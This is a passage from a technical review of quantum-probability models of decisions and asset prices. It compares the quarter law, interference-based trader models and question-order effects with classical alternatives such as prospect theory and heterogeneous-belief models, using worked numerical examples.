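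The theory still could not predict the proportions of gains and losses realised that Odean measured. The 75 per cent applies to someone who has to decide about one share, whereas investors hold several shares and sell none of them on most days. A prediction would need to specify how often an investor considers selling, what she expects each share to do and how she chooses among her holdings, and to explain why the rest of her portfolio matters.

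Yukalov has a formula for more than two options, in which the attraction terms q fall in equal steps. For four options they are 3/8, 1/8, −1/8 and −3/8. If an investor has to sell one of four shares and the utility term f is ¼ for each sale, the least attractive sale has a probability of ¼ − 3/8 = −1/8. Probabilities can't be negative, so the formula would need correcting before anyone could use it for a portfolio.

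### Tests on risky choices

Favre and colleagues tested the quarter law on 27 people, who each made 200 choices between a gamble for 50 Swiss francs and a smaller sure sum. The chance of winning ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Each participant received the result of one randomly chosen decision. The researchers grouped choices with nearly the same f and compared f with the share who took the gamble.

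When f was 0.5, about 21 per cent took the gamble, so q was −0.29, close to the prediction. Across all values of f, the average size of q was 0.17 when the researchers pooled everyone's choices and 0.21 when they averaged each person's choices first. They consider both figures consistent with 0.25 because they compare the gap with the standard deviation, but both are at least four standard errors below it. Favre and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to an unrepresentative sample.

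The law described individuals poorly. One person seems to have taken whichever option had the higher expected value, while another chose the sure sum until the gamble was far better. The study did not fit prospect theory to the same choices. It also included no losses, so it could not test the reversal in the disposition example.

In his second test of the quarter law, Yukalov uses a larger experiment with losses and reports an average q of 0.22. But his tables list 67 of the 91 pairs of lotteries, because he leaves out those in which q was smaller than 0.1 in both sessions. With the other 24 included, the average would be below 0.19.

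The size of q also depends on the rule for f. Offered a sure £20 or a sure £10, everyone would take the £20. Its f is only 0.67, so q has to be 0.33, even though the choice involves no doubt or conflict. Part of what the theory attributes to emotion may therefore come from calculating f as a share of total expected value.

The quarter law fits some well-known experiments better. In Tversky and Shafir's two-stage gamble, the rate of playing again, averaged over wins and losses, was 64 per cent. Yukalov assumes that people find it unattractive to play again without knowing the first result, and subtracts 25 percentage points. This gives 39 per cent, against the 36 per cent observed. For Ellsberg's two urns, the law predicts that 75 per cent will prefer the known urn if people think the colours in the other are equally likely. Sozzo found 82 and 84 per cent.

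The later experiment by Broekaert and colleagues is a harder test of the quarter law, using the same gamble. The same subtraction predicts that about 42 per cent of the group who saw known results first, and about 37 per cent of the other group, would play without news. The actual rates were 67 and 70 per cent. The quarter law cannot explain this difference from the 1992 result, because it gives no reason why acting without news would be unattractive in one experiment and not in the other.

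### Fitting q instead of fixing it

In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023) compared the theory directly with prospect theory, using the larger experiment from which Yukalov took his average of 0.22. In that experiment, 142 people in Berlin chose between two lotteries in each of 91 pairs, with outcomes from −100 to +100. They faced the same pairs again about two weeks later, and part of their payment depended on one of the lotteries. On average, people changed their answer for 29 per cent of the pairs, so any model that predicts a fixed choice for each person will make many mistakes.

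The classical model in the comparison was cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, with an S-shaped curve that turns the difference in value between two lotteries into a choice probability. It has five parameters. The quantum model uses this probability as f and adds

q = m × tanh(a × (U(A) − U(B))),

where m is the smaller of f and 1 − f, and tanh is a curve that rises from −1 to 1. U is the expected utility of each lottery for a person with a constant aversion to risk. The formula adds two parameters: a and the degree of risk aversion. If a is zero, the model becomes the classical one.

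| | Prospect theory | Quantum model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for the group | 5 | 7 |
| Typical error in predicting the share choosing a lottery, second session | 9.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Individual choices predicted correctly, second session | 73% | 74% |

The larger model fitted significantly better even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and its advantage carried over to the second session. But that session used the same people and the same lotteries, so it did not show whether the model could predict choices by other people or between other lotteries. Kovalenko and colleagues argue that no model could predict individuals' choices much better, because those choices are partly random.

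The fitted q was small except when a lottery involved a large loss. The added term in effect penalized large losses more heavily than small ones, and the estimated loss aversion fell from 1.11 to 1.02. A classical model with a more flexible value function might improve as much, but the study did not include one.

The fitted q also lowers the predicted probability of gambling in the disposition example. A person with a constant aversion to risk would rather lose £50 for certain than take an even chance of losing £100, so q in this model favours the sure loss, whereas Yukalov's rule favours the gamble. Any tendency to gamble on losses has to come from the prospect-theory part of the model.

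### How much the quantum derivation contributes

Once the quarter law or a fitted formula determines q, the quantum derivation adds little. Yukalov largely accepts this. In his 2022 paper, he states p = f + q as an axiom and derives the quarter law without quantum theory. In the 2023 review, he writes that describing the effect of emotions does not necessarily require quantum techniques, though he still regards them as a useful source of ideas.

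Yukalov (2020), in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, described quantum theory as a convenient language for human decisions. Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, keep f, q and the quarter law but reject the quantum description of thinking. They object that it brings in many parameters whose values are unknown, and that it is pointless to fit some of them to the experiments they are meant to explain.

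The derivation does impose one restriction, which the quarter law breaks. With two routes of lengths r and s to an option, the interference term 2rs cosθ is at most r² + s², so q is at most f and p is at most 2f. In Yukalov's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma, f for cooperating is 0.095, so the two-route model allows p to be at most 0.19. Adding 0.25 instead gives 0.345, which is close to the 37 per cent of people who cooperated when they did not know the other player's move. The formula that Kovalenko and colleagues fitted stays within the limit, because its q is never larger than f or 1 − f.

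More hidden states would raise the limit, except when f is zero. Every route then has zero length, so p must also be zero. Yet Yukalov's tables include five options with an f of 0.00, each chosen by between 27 and 45 per cent of people. These options were probably refusals of a bet that could win or lose money, since refusing has an expected value of zero.

The interference derivation therefore cannot be combined with this rule for f. Yukalov's classical version avoids the contradiction because it adds q to f as a number, without deriving q from routes or angles.

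## Traders with ambiguous and differing beliefs: a quantum model of asset prices

Quantum decision theory predicts how one person, or the average member of a group, will choose. But a share price depends on many traders, who often expect different things from the same share. Economists call these differing expectations heterogeneous beliefs, and worked out how they affect prices long before anyone applied quantum probability to the question.

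### How disagreement raises a price

Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, asked what a share is worth when traders have the same information but draw different conclusions from it. Their traders are neutral towards risk, and each group has enough money to buy every share. Traders cannot sell short, that is, sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Pessimists can therefore only stay out of the market, and the group that values the share most sets the price.

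In the example, a share pays a dividend of either 1 or 0 each period, and money received next period is worth three quarters of the same sum today. Two groups of traders disagree about how one dividend affects the next.

| Last dividend | Chance of a dividend next, group 1 | Chance of a dividend next, group 2 | Value if held forever, group 1 | Value if held forever, group 2 | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
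| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.08 |

Group 2 values the share more highly than group 1 does whatever the last dividend was, at 1.45 after a period without a dividend and 1.91 after a period with one. Group 2 would still not own all the shares at these prices, because after a period without a dividend, group 1 thinks a dividend is more likely than group 2 does. A trader in group 1 can buy at 1.45, wait for a dividend and sell to group 2 for 1.91. She values this plan at 1.75, so the price cannot stay at 1.45.

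Group 2 can then plan to sell to group 1 at 1.75 when the dividends stop, which raises the share's value after a dividend from 1.91 to 2.03. Each increase leads to another, smaller one, until the prices settle at 24/13 and 27/13. (The paper mistakenly gives the second price as 2.04 instead of 2.08.) These prices are 27 and 9 per cent above the most any trader would pay if she had to keep the share forever. Harrison and Kreps call it speculative behaviour when traders pay extra for the right to resell.

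Their traders are certain of their own odds and don't revise them, whatever dividends they see. *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, working paper 2002, published 2003) attributes the disagreement to overconfidence. All traders see the same dividends and the same two streams of news about the company, but they fall into two groups, and each overrates the accuracy of a different stream. The same news therefore moves the two groups' forecasts by different amounts, and which group is more optimistic changes over time.

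Whoever owns the share also owns an option to sell it to the other group when that group becomes more optimistic. The bubble is the value of this option, and it grows with the traders' overconfidence and the volatility of the company's business. If trading costs nothing, the owner sells as soon as the other group's forecast overtakes hers. A trading tax makes her wait for a wider gap, but she earns more on each sale. In Scheinkman and Xiong's calibration, a tax of about 1 per cent cuts the bubble by only about a tenth.

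Existing models of disagreement among traders make the price depend on observable factors, such as trading costs. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, added the number of shares available to trade, which increases when restrictions on insider selling expire. A quantum model of disagreement has to compete with theories that already make such predictions.

### When disagreement looks like ambiguity aversion

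Disagreement can also make a market behave as if its traders disliked ambiguity, even when none of them do. Norman (2026) proves this in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* for markets where people can trade claims on every possible state of the world.

In his example, the state will be either L or H. Trader A starts with a claim to one unit of goods in L, and trader B starts with a claim to one unit in H. Both have square-root utility. A thinks H has a probability of 1/2, and B thinks it is 3/4. When they trade, a claim to goods in H costs 1.93 times as much as a claim to goods in L, which implies a probability of 65.9 per cent for H.

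Economists often replace such a market with a single imaginary person whose preferences would produce the same prices. An expected-utility maximiser with a belief of 65.9 per cent would reproduce the prices and the amounts traded. But this person would match the value that each trader placed on an extra claim only if the economy had about 6 per cent fewer goods.

Norman leaves the goods unchanged and instead makes the imaginary person a Choquet decision-maker, with weights of 0.321 on L and 0.649 on H. The weights add up to 0.97, which is less than 1, so she is ambiguity-averse. She behaves like a maxmin decision-maker who puts the probability of H between 64.9 and 67.9 per cent.

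The theorem requires the total amount of goods to be the same in every state, or an earlier stage in which people can invest to even it out. It also does not apply to the market of Harrison and Kreps, who note that the extra that traders pay for the right to resell disappears if they can buy and sell every claim without restriction. Where the theorem holds, though, prices that reflect ambiguity aversion are not evidence that any individual trader is averse to ambiguity.

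### Ambiguity as the source of disagreement

Khrennikova and Patra (2019), in *Asset trading under non-classical ambiguity and heterogeneous beliefs*, reverse this order, so that ambiguity in each trader's mind causes the disagreement. Their traders know the market imperfectly, so they start with different and unsettled beliefs, and they are unsure of the probabilities of next period's prices and dividends. They have no private information and, unlike the two groups in Harrison and Kreps, no firm opinions.

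Khrennikova and Patra's model relaxes an assumption that Harrison and Kreps themselves called heroic. Harrison and Kreps's traders disagree about the chances of future events but agree on exactly what the share would cost after each one. Khrennikova and Patra's traders are unsure about the price as well as the company.

The model treats the dividend and the price as incompatible questions. Their operators do not commute, so applying them in a different order gives a different result. A trader therefore has no joint probability for "a good dividend and a rising price". Trading takes place in separate periods, and each dividend signal or price change moves the trader's belief state to the axis that represents that outcome.

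Optimists and pessimists have different belief states, so the model represents the market as a mixed state, the weighted collection used earlier for groups. The incompatibility applies only to traders' expectations. Past dividends and prices are public records, so anyone can count how often a good dividend and a price rise occurred together.

### A numerical example

Suppose a share will trade at either £110 or £90 next period. A trader's belief state gives a 60 per cent chance of a good dividend signal (S+) and a 40 per cent chance of a bad one (S−). If the signal is good, she will put the chance of a rise (P+) at 80 per cent, and if it is bad, at 20 per cent. By the law of total probability, her chance of a rise before the signal should be

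0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56,

and her expected price 0.56 × £110 + 0.44 × £90 = £101.20.

In the quantum model, she has not settled the dividend question, so the routes to a rise through a good and a bad signal interfere. With cosθ = 0.5, an angle of 60°, the interference term is

2 × 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.196.

Her chance of a rise is then 0.756 and her expected price is £105.12. If cosθ is −0.5 instead, with the other numbers unchanged, they fall to 0.364 and £97.28. Across all possible angles, the chance of a rise ranges from 0.168 to 0.952, and the expected price from £93.36 to £109.04.

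The probabilities also depend on whether the trader learns about the dividend or the price first. With cosθ = 0.5 they are:

| Outcomes | Dividend first | Price first |
|---|---|---|
| Good dividend, rise | 0.480 | 0.605 |
| Good dividend, fall | 0.120 | 0.049 |
| Bad dividend, rise | 0.080 | 0.151 |
| Bad dividend, fall | 0.320 | 0.195 |

A trader who sees the price first has a 65 per cent chance of then judging the dividend good, up from 60.

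Khrennikova and Patra connect the lack of a joint distribution with attraction or aversion to ambiguity when traders interpret public signals. In the example, the positive interference term reflects optimism about the price, not attraction to ambiguity, which a single belief state cannot produce. The term makes the trader keener to buy while the dividend is uncertain, as attraction to ambiguity would. But it also lowers the probability she gives to a fall by the same 0.196, so she would be less willing than a classical trader to bet on a fall.

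Classical models can also explain why traders react differently to the same news. In *Trading Ambiguity*, Mukerji, Ozsoylev and Tallon (2018) use a version of the smooth model in which investors differ in how much they dislike ambiguity. In this model, earnings announcements can cause heavy trading with little change in price, as often happens in real markets.

### Volatility around an announcement

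Khrennikova and Patra suggest that the interference term could provide a testable prediction about excess volatility, meaning price movements larger than the news justifies. The example shows how this might work if the share trades at the price this trader expects.

Before the signal, her expected price for the share is £105.12. A good signal moves it to 0.8 × £110 + 0.2 × £90 = £106, and a bad one moves it to £94. A classical trader would start at £101.20 and move to the same two prices.

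| | Price before | Change after a good signal | Change after a bad signal | Average change | Typical size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | £101.20 | +£4.80 | −£7.20 | £0 | £5.88 |
| cosθ = 0.5 | £105.12 | +£0.88 | −£11.12 | −£3.92 | £7.07 |
| cosθ = −0.5 | £97.28 | +£8.72 | −£3.28 | +£3.92 | £7.07 |

The last column is the root mean square, found by squaring the two changes, averaging them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and taking the square root. Interference of either sign raises it by 20 per cent.

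The column of average changes gives a sharper test. A classical trader's price equals the average of the prices she expects after the signal, so it should not change on average, but with interference it does. If cosθ is 0.5, a trader who noticed this could sell before each announcement, buy back afterwards and gain £3.92 a time on average. Such trading would tend to remove the pattern, unless a ban on short sales stopped everyone who didn't already own the share.

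The prediction needs a value for the angle θ from another source, however. Without one, the model is consistent with prices that rise, fall or stay the same on average after announcements. Khrennikova and Patra report no data and give no way to measure θ in advance.

### What the phase between the groups measures

The interference term in Khrennikova and Patra's model of the whole market depends on a phase, or angle, between the beliefs of optimists and pessimists. This phase does not measure how strongly the two groups disagree.

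Suppose that 60 per cent of traders are optimists, who put the chance of a rise at 80 per cent, and 40 per cent are pessimists, who put it at 20 per cent. These are the same numbers as in the example, with "the trader is an optimist" in place of "the signal is good". The average forecast is 56 per cent. If the market as a whole were in a superposition of the optimists' state and the pessimists' state, with cosθ = 0.5, its chance of a rise would be 75.6 per cent.

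The angle θ determines only how far the market's probability departs from the average of its members' probabilities. The disagreement between 80 and 20 per cent is the same for every value of θ. θ also does not measure how often optimists and pessimists trade with or copy each other, because the model has no rule linking θ to either.

Such a departure cannot occur in a mixed state, because the phase between the two groups drops out of the calculation. A market in a superposition would have to be more than a collection of people who already hold one view or the other, and it is hard to say what else it would be.

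The price a trader expects can depend on the phase between the part of their belief state that expects a good dividend and the part that expects a bad one. Two groups of traders might both put the chance of a good signal at 60 per cent, and the chance of a rise at 80 per cent after a good signal and 20 per cent after a bad one. If the phase angle is 60° for the first group and 120° for the second, the first expects a price of £105.12 and the second £97.28. The groups disagree about the share before the signal but agree once they have seen it.

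This is probably the most interesting form of the model, since classical traders who agreed on all these numbers could not disagree about the price. Researchers could test it by asking traders to estimate the chances of a good dividend, of a rise after each signal, and of a rise with no signal, then checking whether those who disagree on the last agree on the rest. But if the groups are the same size, their interference terms cancel, and the average forecast for the market is the classical £101.20.

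The mixed state also differs from Norman's imaginary trader. Its probabilities of a rise and a fall, 0.56 and 0.44, add up to one, so it shows no ambiguity aversion, although the model starts from ambiguity.

### Public news and the market price

In the two-dimensional model, a shared signal ends the disagreement at once. When the company announces a good dividend, the belief states of optimists and pessimists both move to S+, and everyone then puts the chance of a rise at 80 per cent. Earlier news also loses its effect, so someone who has seen ten bad dividends and then a good one has the same belief state as someone who has seen only the good one.

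Bayesian traders' beliefs converge more slowly. The QuantEcon online lecture *Speculative Behavior with Bayesian Learning* describes Stephen Morris's 1996 model, in which Harrison and Kreps's traders update their beliefs as dividends arrive. If an optimist starts as if she had seen two good dividends and one bad one, and a pessimist as if he had seen the reverse, they put the chance of a good dividend at 67 and 33 per cent respectively. After one good dividend, their estimates rise to 75 and 50 per cent, and after ten dividends they still differ by about 8 percentage points.

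Traders in the quantum model could keep disagreeing if the two groups had different price axes, so that a good dividend meant an 80 per cent chance of a price rise to one group and 60 per cent to the other. But they would then disagree firmly about what dividends imply, as Harrison and Kreps assumed, and ambiguity would no longer be the cause. Larger Hilbert spaces could also preserve some disagreement, but the modeller would have to choose more numbers.

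In two dimensions, the conditional probabilities must also be symmetric and doubly stochastic, so an 80 per cent chance of a rise after a good dividend means a 20 per cent chance after a bad one. Both groups of traders in Harrison and Kreps's model, the best-known classical example, break this condition if it is applied to successive dividends. Group 1's chances of a dividend after a 0 and after a 1 add up to 5/6 and group 2's to 13/12, but the condition requires a sum of 1. The quantum model therefore cannot represent either group.

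The step from beliefs to a price is the least developed part of the theory. Suppose half the traders expect £105.12 and half expect £97.28. The price could be the average, £101.20. If nobody can sell short and the optimists have enough money, it would be £105.12, or possibly higher if they hoped to resell. Choosing between these prices requires assumptions about who can trade, how much money they have and how many shares exist. Khrennikova and Patra say little about these assumptions, which largely determine prices in the classical models. Interference changes traders' forecasts, but the bubble in Harrison and Kreps comes from the short-sale ban and the chance to resell.

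Like the λ model, this model does not include the purchase price, so it cannot by itself explain why owners are more willing to sell an asset when its price is above what they paid.

### Beliefs that change over time

An earlier paper, *Application of quantum master equation for long-term prognosis of asset-prices* (Khrennikova, 2016), models prices over longer periods. It represents the prices of several assets as a superposition that interacts with a "financial bath" of traders' expectations and news from the media and politicians. A quantum master equation, which physicists use for a system in contact with its surroundings, describes how the bath gradually resolves the uncertainty about prices. Khrennikova illustrates the method by simulating two assets whose returns interact more strongly than ordinary statistical correlation allows.

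Such an effect would be difficult to see in market data. The recorded prices of two shares on the same days always have an ordinary joint distribution, so a statistician can describe any dependence between them without quantum theory. The simulation shows how the equations behave, but evidence that they describe real prices would have to come from forecasts that are more accurate than classical ones.

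Bagarello, Gargano and Khrennikova (2025), in *From Classical Rationality to Contextual Reasoning*, also let the belief state change between observations, through an operator that can include the effects of news. They apply the formalism to successive prices of one share. In their model, the chance that a trader who has just seen a rise expects another is the squared overlap between the "rise" axes of the two periods.

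If the overlap is above one half, the trader believes in trends; if it is below, she expects reversals. The model gives no reason to prefer either case. Explaining the disposition effect this way requires an overlap below one half, but Weber and Camerer's experiment with automatic sales is evidence against a belief in reversals as the full explanation.

### Shares judged one after another

The same paper extends the idea to portfolios. An investor who owns shares A and B considers them in turn. The questions "will A rise?" and "will B rise?" are incompatible, so she has no joint probability for the two prices, and her forecasts depend on which share she considers first.

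This example reuses the earlier figures, with A in place of the dividend and B in place of the price. Each share will be worth £110 or £90. When each is judged alone, A has a 60 per cent chance of rising and B has a 75.6 per cent chance.

| | Expected price of A | Expected price of B | Total | Chance that both fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers A first | £102.00 | £101.20 | £203.20 | 32.0% |
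| Considers B first | £103.07 | £105.12 | £208.19 | 19.5% |

The same two shares are worth £5 more in total if she starts with B, and the risk of losing on both is much smaller. An investor like this could not diversify by the textbook method, which needs a single joint distribution.

Bagarello and colleagues connect this with narrow framing, the habit of judging each investment or period separately instead of looking at the total. Under prospect theory, for example, a person offered Tversky and Shafir's gamble twice turns it down both times if she judges each bet separately, but accepts if she judges the two together.

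In this classical account, separate judgements do not influence each other, and the order in which she considers the bets makes no difference, whereas in the quantum account each judgement changes the next. Evidence that people judge their investments one by one therefore does not show that they judge them in the way the quantum model describes.

The evidence on narrow framing is mixed. The paper cites a 2017 experiment in which Beshears, Choi and colleagues tested whether people take more risk when they see the return on a whole portfolio instead of on each asset. They found that this made no difference to how much people invested in shares once the experiment resembled real investing. Bagarello and colleagues present no new data. In the rest of their paper, they propose AI systems, such as quantum neural networks, that could learn investors' context-dependent preferences.

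Judging shares in sequence is nevertheless the only idea in the quantum literature on trading that bears directly on the portfolio result of Engelberg and colleagues, who found that investors favoured selling winners mainly when their other shares were at a loss. In an example from Bagarello and colleagues, an investor's estimate of the probability that share B will rise drops from 75.6 to 20 per cent after she concludes that share A will fall. Similarly, an investor who has just looked at her losing shares may become pessimistic about a winner and sell it.

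But she should also be gloomy about her other losing shares and sell those more readily, whereas Engelberg and colleagues found that the chance of selling a loser barely changed. The direction of the influence also depends on how the modeller places the axes, and a different placement would make her more hopeful about B after a fall in A.

An experiment could test the idea without fitting an angle. Researchers would show people two shares in random order and ask after each whether it will rise or fall. If the answers are projections, as in the paper, the QQ equality requires the proportion of people who give matching answers for the two shares to be equal in both orders. In the example, this proportion is 80 per cent in both orders, although the chance of predicting that both shares will fall differs by 12.5 percentage points.

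## Can classical models reproduce the same behaviour?

If people judged two shares in random order and gave both the same answer equally often in either order, the result would fit a quantum model. It would be evidence against classical probability only if classical models could not fit it too. Researchers who claim that classical models fail have relied mostly on the disjunction effect, in which people are less willing to act before they know a result than after learning it, whichever result it is.

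### The argument from total probability

In the pooled data from the Portfolio game, 54.9 per cent of participants played on after a win, 67 per cent after a loss and 50 per cent without news. Proponents of a quantum model argue that these figures violate the law of total probability. A participant without news has either won or lost, so by this law her chance of playing is an average of her chance given a win and her chance given a loss. They take these two chances from the participants who knew their results, which means the average must lie between 54.9 and 67 per cent. Only 50 per cent of participants without news played, so they conclude that the law has failed and quantum probability should replace it.

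*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) shows that the argument depends on what "won" and "lost" mean. If the words describe the actual result, the law of total probability applies, but the rates among participants who were told the result are the wrong numbers to put into it. A participant who was not told cannot react to the result, so she plays with probability 0.50 whether she has won or lost. The law then gives 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.50, and it would hold for any other rate too.

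If the words describe what the participant believes, the informed rates are relevant only if believing in a win is the same as knowing about it. The law then gives a figure between 54.9 and 67 per cent only if everyone without news is already certain of a win or certain of a loss, and few people would be certain of either after a bet with even odds.

### A classical model with undecided people

Nasu and Maruyama drop the assumption of certainty. In their model, a number between 0 and 1 represents how strongly each person expects one of the two results, and people are grouped by this number. Only the groups at the two ends choose as informed people do, while those in between have their own choice rate.

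For the Portfolio game, suppose that a quarter of the participants without news feel sure they have won, a quarter feel sure they have lost and half are undecided. If 39 per cent of the undecided half play, the total is

0.25 × 0.549 + 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.50,

which is the observed rate, with no interference term.

Nasu and Maruyama prove that three groups are enough to match any three choice rates strictly between 0 and 1. Let W, L and N be the rates after a win, after a loss and without news, and let each of the two certain groups make up a share t of the people. The undecided must then play at the rate

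(N − t × (W + L)) ÷ (1 − 2t).

This rate lies between 0 and 1 whenever t is smaller than both N ÷ 2 and (1 − N) ÷ 2, and t can always be that small. The model can therefore match every set of three such rates that a quantum model can produce.

The reverse is not true, as the prisoner's dilemma experiment that Shafir and Tversky published in 1992 shows. Players defected in 97 per cent of games when they knew that their opponent had defected, in 84 per cent when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and in 63 per cent when they did not know. Suppose that a player's belief state gives a probability w that she expects defection, and that news projects the state onto one expectation. Her chance of cooperating without news is then at most

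(√(0.03 × w) + √(0.16 × (1 − w)))²,

which never exceeds 0.19, whatever the value of w. The observed rate was 0.37. A simple projection model therefore cannot fit the best-known disjunction data from this game. The classical model can, for example with 10 per cent of players certain of each move and 56 per cent of the rest defecting.

A weakness of the classical model is that it can fit the Portfolio game result under very different assumptions about undecided participants. They could be 18 per cent of the sample, none of whom play, or the whole sample, half of whom play. The experiment did not measure how many people were undecided or how often they played. The instructions gave the odds as exactly even, so perhaps everyone was undecided, in which case the model only restates that 50 per cent played. The model refutes the claim that classical probability cannot fit the data, but it does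 not explain why undecided people would play less.

A classical model that reproduces these choices does not make them consistent with the sure-thing principle. By the disjunction law, at least 81 per cent of players should have defected without news, but only 63 per cent did. Unless chance variation in people's answers explains the gap, some players broke the principle. Their choices conflict with Savage's theory of rational choice but not with the rules of probability.

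Researchers could test the model by asking people without news how likely they think each result is and checking whether those who are least sure play least. The question might change the choice, so some participants should answer it only after choosing.

### Answers that change the state

Tull and Ozawa show that order effects rule out only classical models in which answering a question leaves the person's state unchanged, so these effects don't require quantum probability.

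For example, the quantum model of the trader who judges a report and predicts a price gave different probabilities for the two question orders. A classical machine with three states, "fresh", "positive" and "negative", reproduces all of them. In the fresh state, she calls the report good with probability 0.5 if asked about it first, or predicts a rise with probability 0.933 if asked about the price first. A favourable answer to either question moves her to the positive state, and an unfavourable one moves her to the negative state. She then answers the other question favourably with probability 0.75 from the positive state and 0.25 from the negative state.

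Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical model of this general kind exists for any data from a sequence of questions, provided that the probabilities of earlier answers do not depend on which questions come later. An experiment normally meets this condition if participants do not know which questions are coming. The states in the proof record the questions and answers so far, and the probabilities of moving between them come from the data. Order effects and interference in such data therefore cannot rule out a classical model.

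A model that stores every result explains little, so researchers have a reason to prefer narrower classes of models. The table compares the main classes.

| Class of model | Order effects? | Order effects and repeatable answers together? | Fits all sequence data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, answering leaves the state unchanged | No | No | No |
| Quantum, projections | Yes | No | No |
| Quantum, POVMs with the standard update | Yes | No | No |
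| Classical, answering may change the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum, general instruments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Supporters of quantum models have mostly compared the first two rows. That comparison favours the quantum model because answers change its state but cannot change the state of the classical model. In the quantum model, however, order effects conflict with giving the same answer when a question is repeated, as *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* pointed out for projections and Tull and Ozawa confirm for POVMs with the standard update. General instruments remove this conflict, but a researcher who allows them has no obvious reason to exclude their classical counterparts.

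### Two judgements at once

Tull and Ozawa propose ruling out classical models more strictly by studying judgements that people make together instead of in sequence. The method comes from the physicist John Bell, who showed in 1964 that some quantum predictions for pairs of particles conflict with a broad class of classical explanations.

In one suggested experiment, people watch a video and answer one question about the sound (whether it was loud, or whether it was far away) and one about the picture (whether it was red, or whether it was natural). The researchers record how often the two answers match for each of the four possible pairs of questions, add three of these rates and subtract the fourth. If the person's mental state is classical and each answer depends only on its own part of that state, the result lies between 0 and 2. A quantum state can raise it to 2.41, for example with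 match rates of 85.4 per cent for three pairs and 14.6 per cent for the fourth.

The test is valid only if the share of people who call the sound loud is the same whichever question they answer about the picture. Earlier studies of how people combine concepts claimed Bell violations, but their data did not meet this condition. Without the assumption that the two judgements use separate parts of the mental state, a classical model can reproduce any data that meet the condition.

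Trading looks like an unpromising place for such a test, because an investor who judges a company's report and its price chart together will probably let one judgement influence the other.

### The question-order equality

In 2013, Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived the QQ equality, under which the answers to two questions agree equally often whichever question comes first. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) illustrates it with a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy.

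| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Called Clinton honest | 50% | 57% |
| Called Gore honest | 60% | 68% |
| Gave different answers about the two | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Each politician's rating moved by seven or eight points with the order, but the rate of disagreement barely changed.

Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues reported in 2014 that the equality held closely in the 72 data sets that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues later used. The national surveys among them had between 651 and 3,006 participants each, according to *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016). This is probably the best evidence for quantum models of judgement, because the projection model implied the equality and the data could have contradicted it.

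Many of the 72 data sets repeat the same questions, so they provide fewer than 72 separate tests. In the list given by Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 26 surveys use one pair of questions, about the president's performance and satisfaction with the country, and another 15 use a pair about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. None of the listed questions concerns investment.

The equality did not hold for a pair of Gallup questions about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) quotes Wang and Busemeyer's explanation that the interviewers gave background information on each player, whereas the equality assumes that only the previous answer changes the respondent's state. The explanation is reasonable, but it also limits the use of the equality in markets, where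 news usually arrives between one judgement and the next. Fuyama and colleagues cite data on readers' responses to literature that also violate the equality.

### Classical routes to the same equality

Classical models can satisfy the QQ equality as well. Kang proves this for a simple rule in which a person repeats her previous answer with a fixed probability and otherwise answers as if the question had come first. If people repeated themselves 40 per cent of the time, Gore's rating after Clinton's would be

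0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 68 = 61 per cent,

and Clinton's after Gore's would be 57 per cent, close to the poll's 60 and 57. The two answers would differ 30 per cent of the time in both orders. That satisfies the equality, but it is well above the 22 per cent in the poll, so the rule is too crude.

The rule also fails across the other surveys. It implies larger order effects when the two questions have very different approval rates. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues tested a version of this model and found a correlation of only 0.04 between predicted and actual effects.

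Ozawa and Khrennikov offer a better classical model, which Tull and Ozawa describe. Each person has an opinion of each politician and one of three habits. After answering about one politician, some people keep their opinion of the other, some switch it to match the answer they just gave, and some switch it to the opposite. The first answer determines everything that follows, so chance enters only through the mix of people in the sample.

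People who switch to the same opinion always give matching answers, and those who switch to the opposite never do. The rest give matching answers if their opinions already matched. None of this depends on the order of the questions, so the equality holds for any mix of people. The model fits the Clinton–Gore poll with an error of 0.75 per cent, and the people in it repeat their earlier answers. However, the model combines four pairs of opinions with three habits, which gives it 11 adjustable proportions, while the poll has only six independent numbers.

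The equality also suggests that the data are not contextual, meaning that the direct influence of one question on the other can account for the effect of order on the answers. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015) shows that data that satisfy the equality exactly cannot be contextual. In Kang's version of the test, data are contextual if the difference in disagreement between the two orders is larger than the combined shift in the two approval rates. The Clinton–Gore poll is not contextual by this test, because the difference is 0.4 percentage points and the combined shift is 15.

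### Tests of reciprocity

The simplest projection model, in which each answer is a single axis, also faces the stricter test that it failed in 65 of the 72 data sets. For the questions about Clinton and Gore, these four probabilities must be equal:

- yes to Gore, after yes to Clinton
- yes to Clinton, after yes to Gore
- no to Gore, after no to Clinton
- no to Clinton, after no to Gore

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call these conditions the Grand Reciprocity equations. The equations follow from the law of reciprocity in quantum mechanics, and they hold even if respondents have different belief states and axes, because averaging over people preserves them.

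Four probabilities allow six pairwise comparisons, and one significant difference is enough to reject the model. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons and still found a median of four failures per data set. The Clinton–Gore poll failed five of the six. The seven data sets with no failures mostly had small samples, so some might fail with more respondents.

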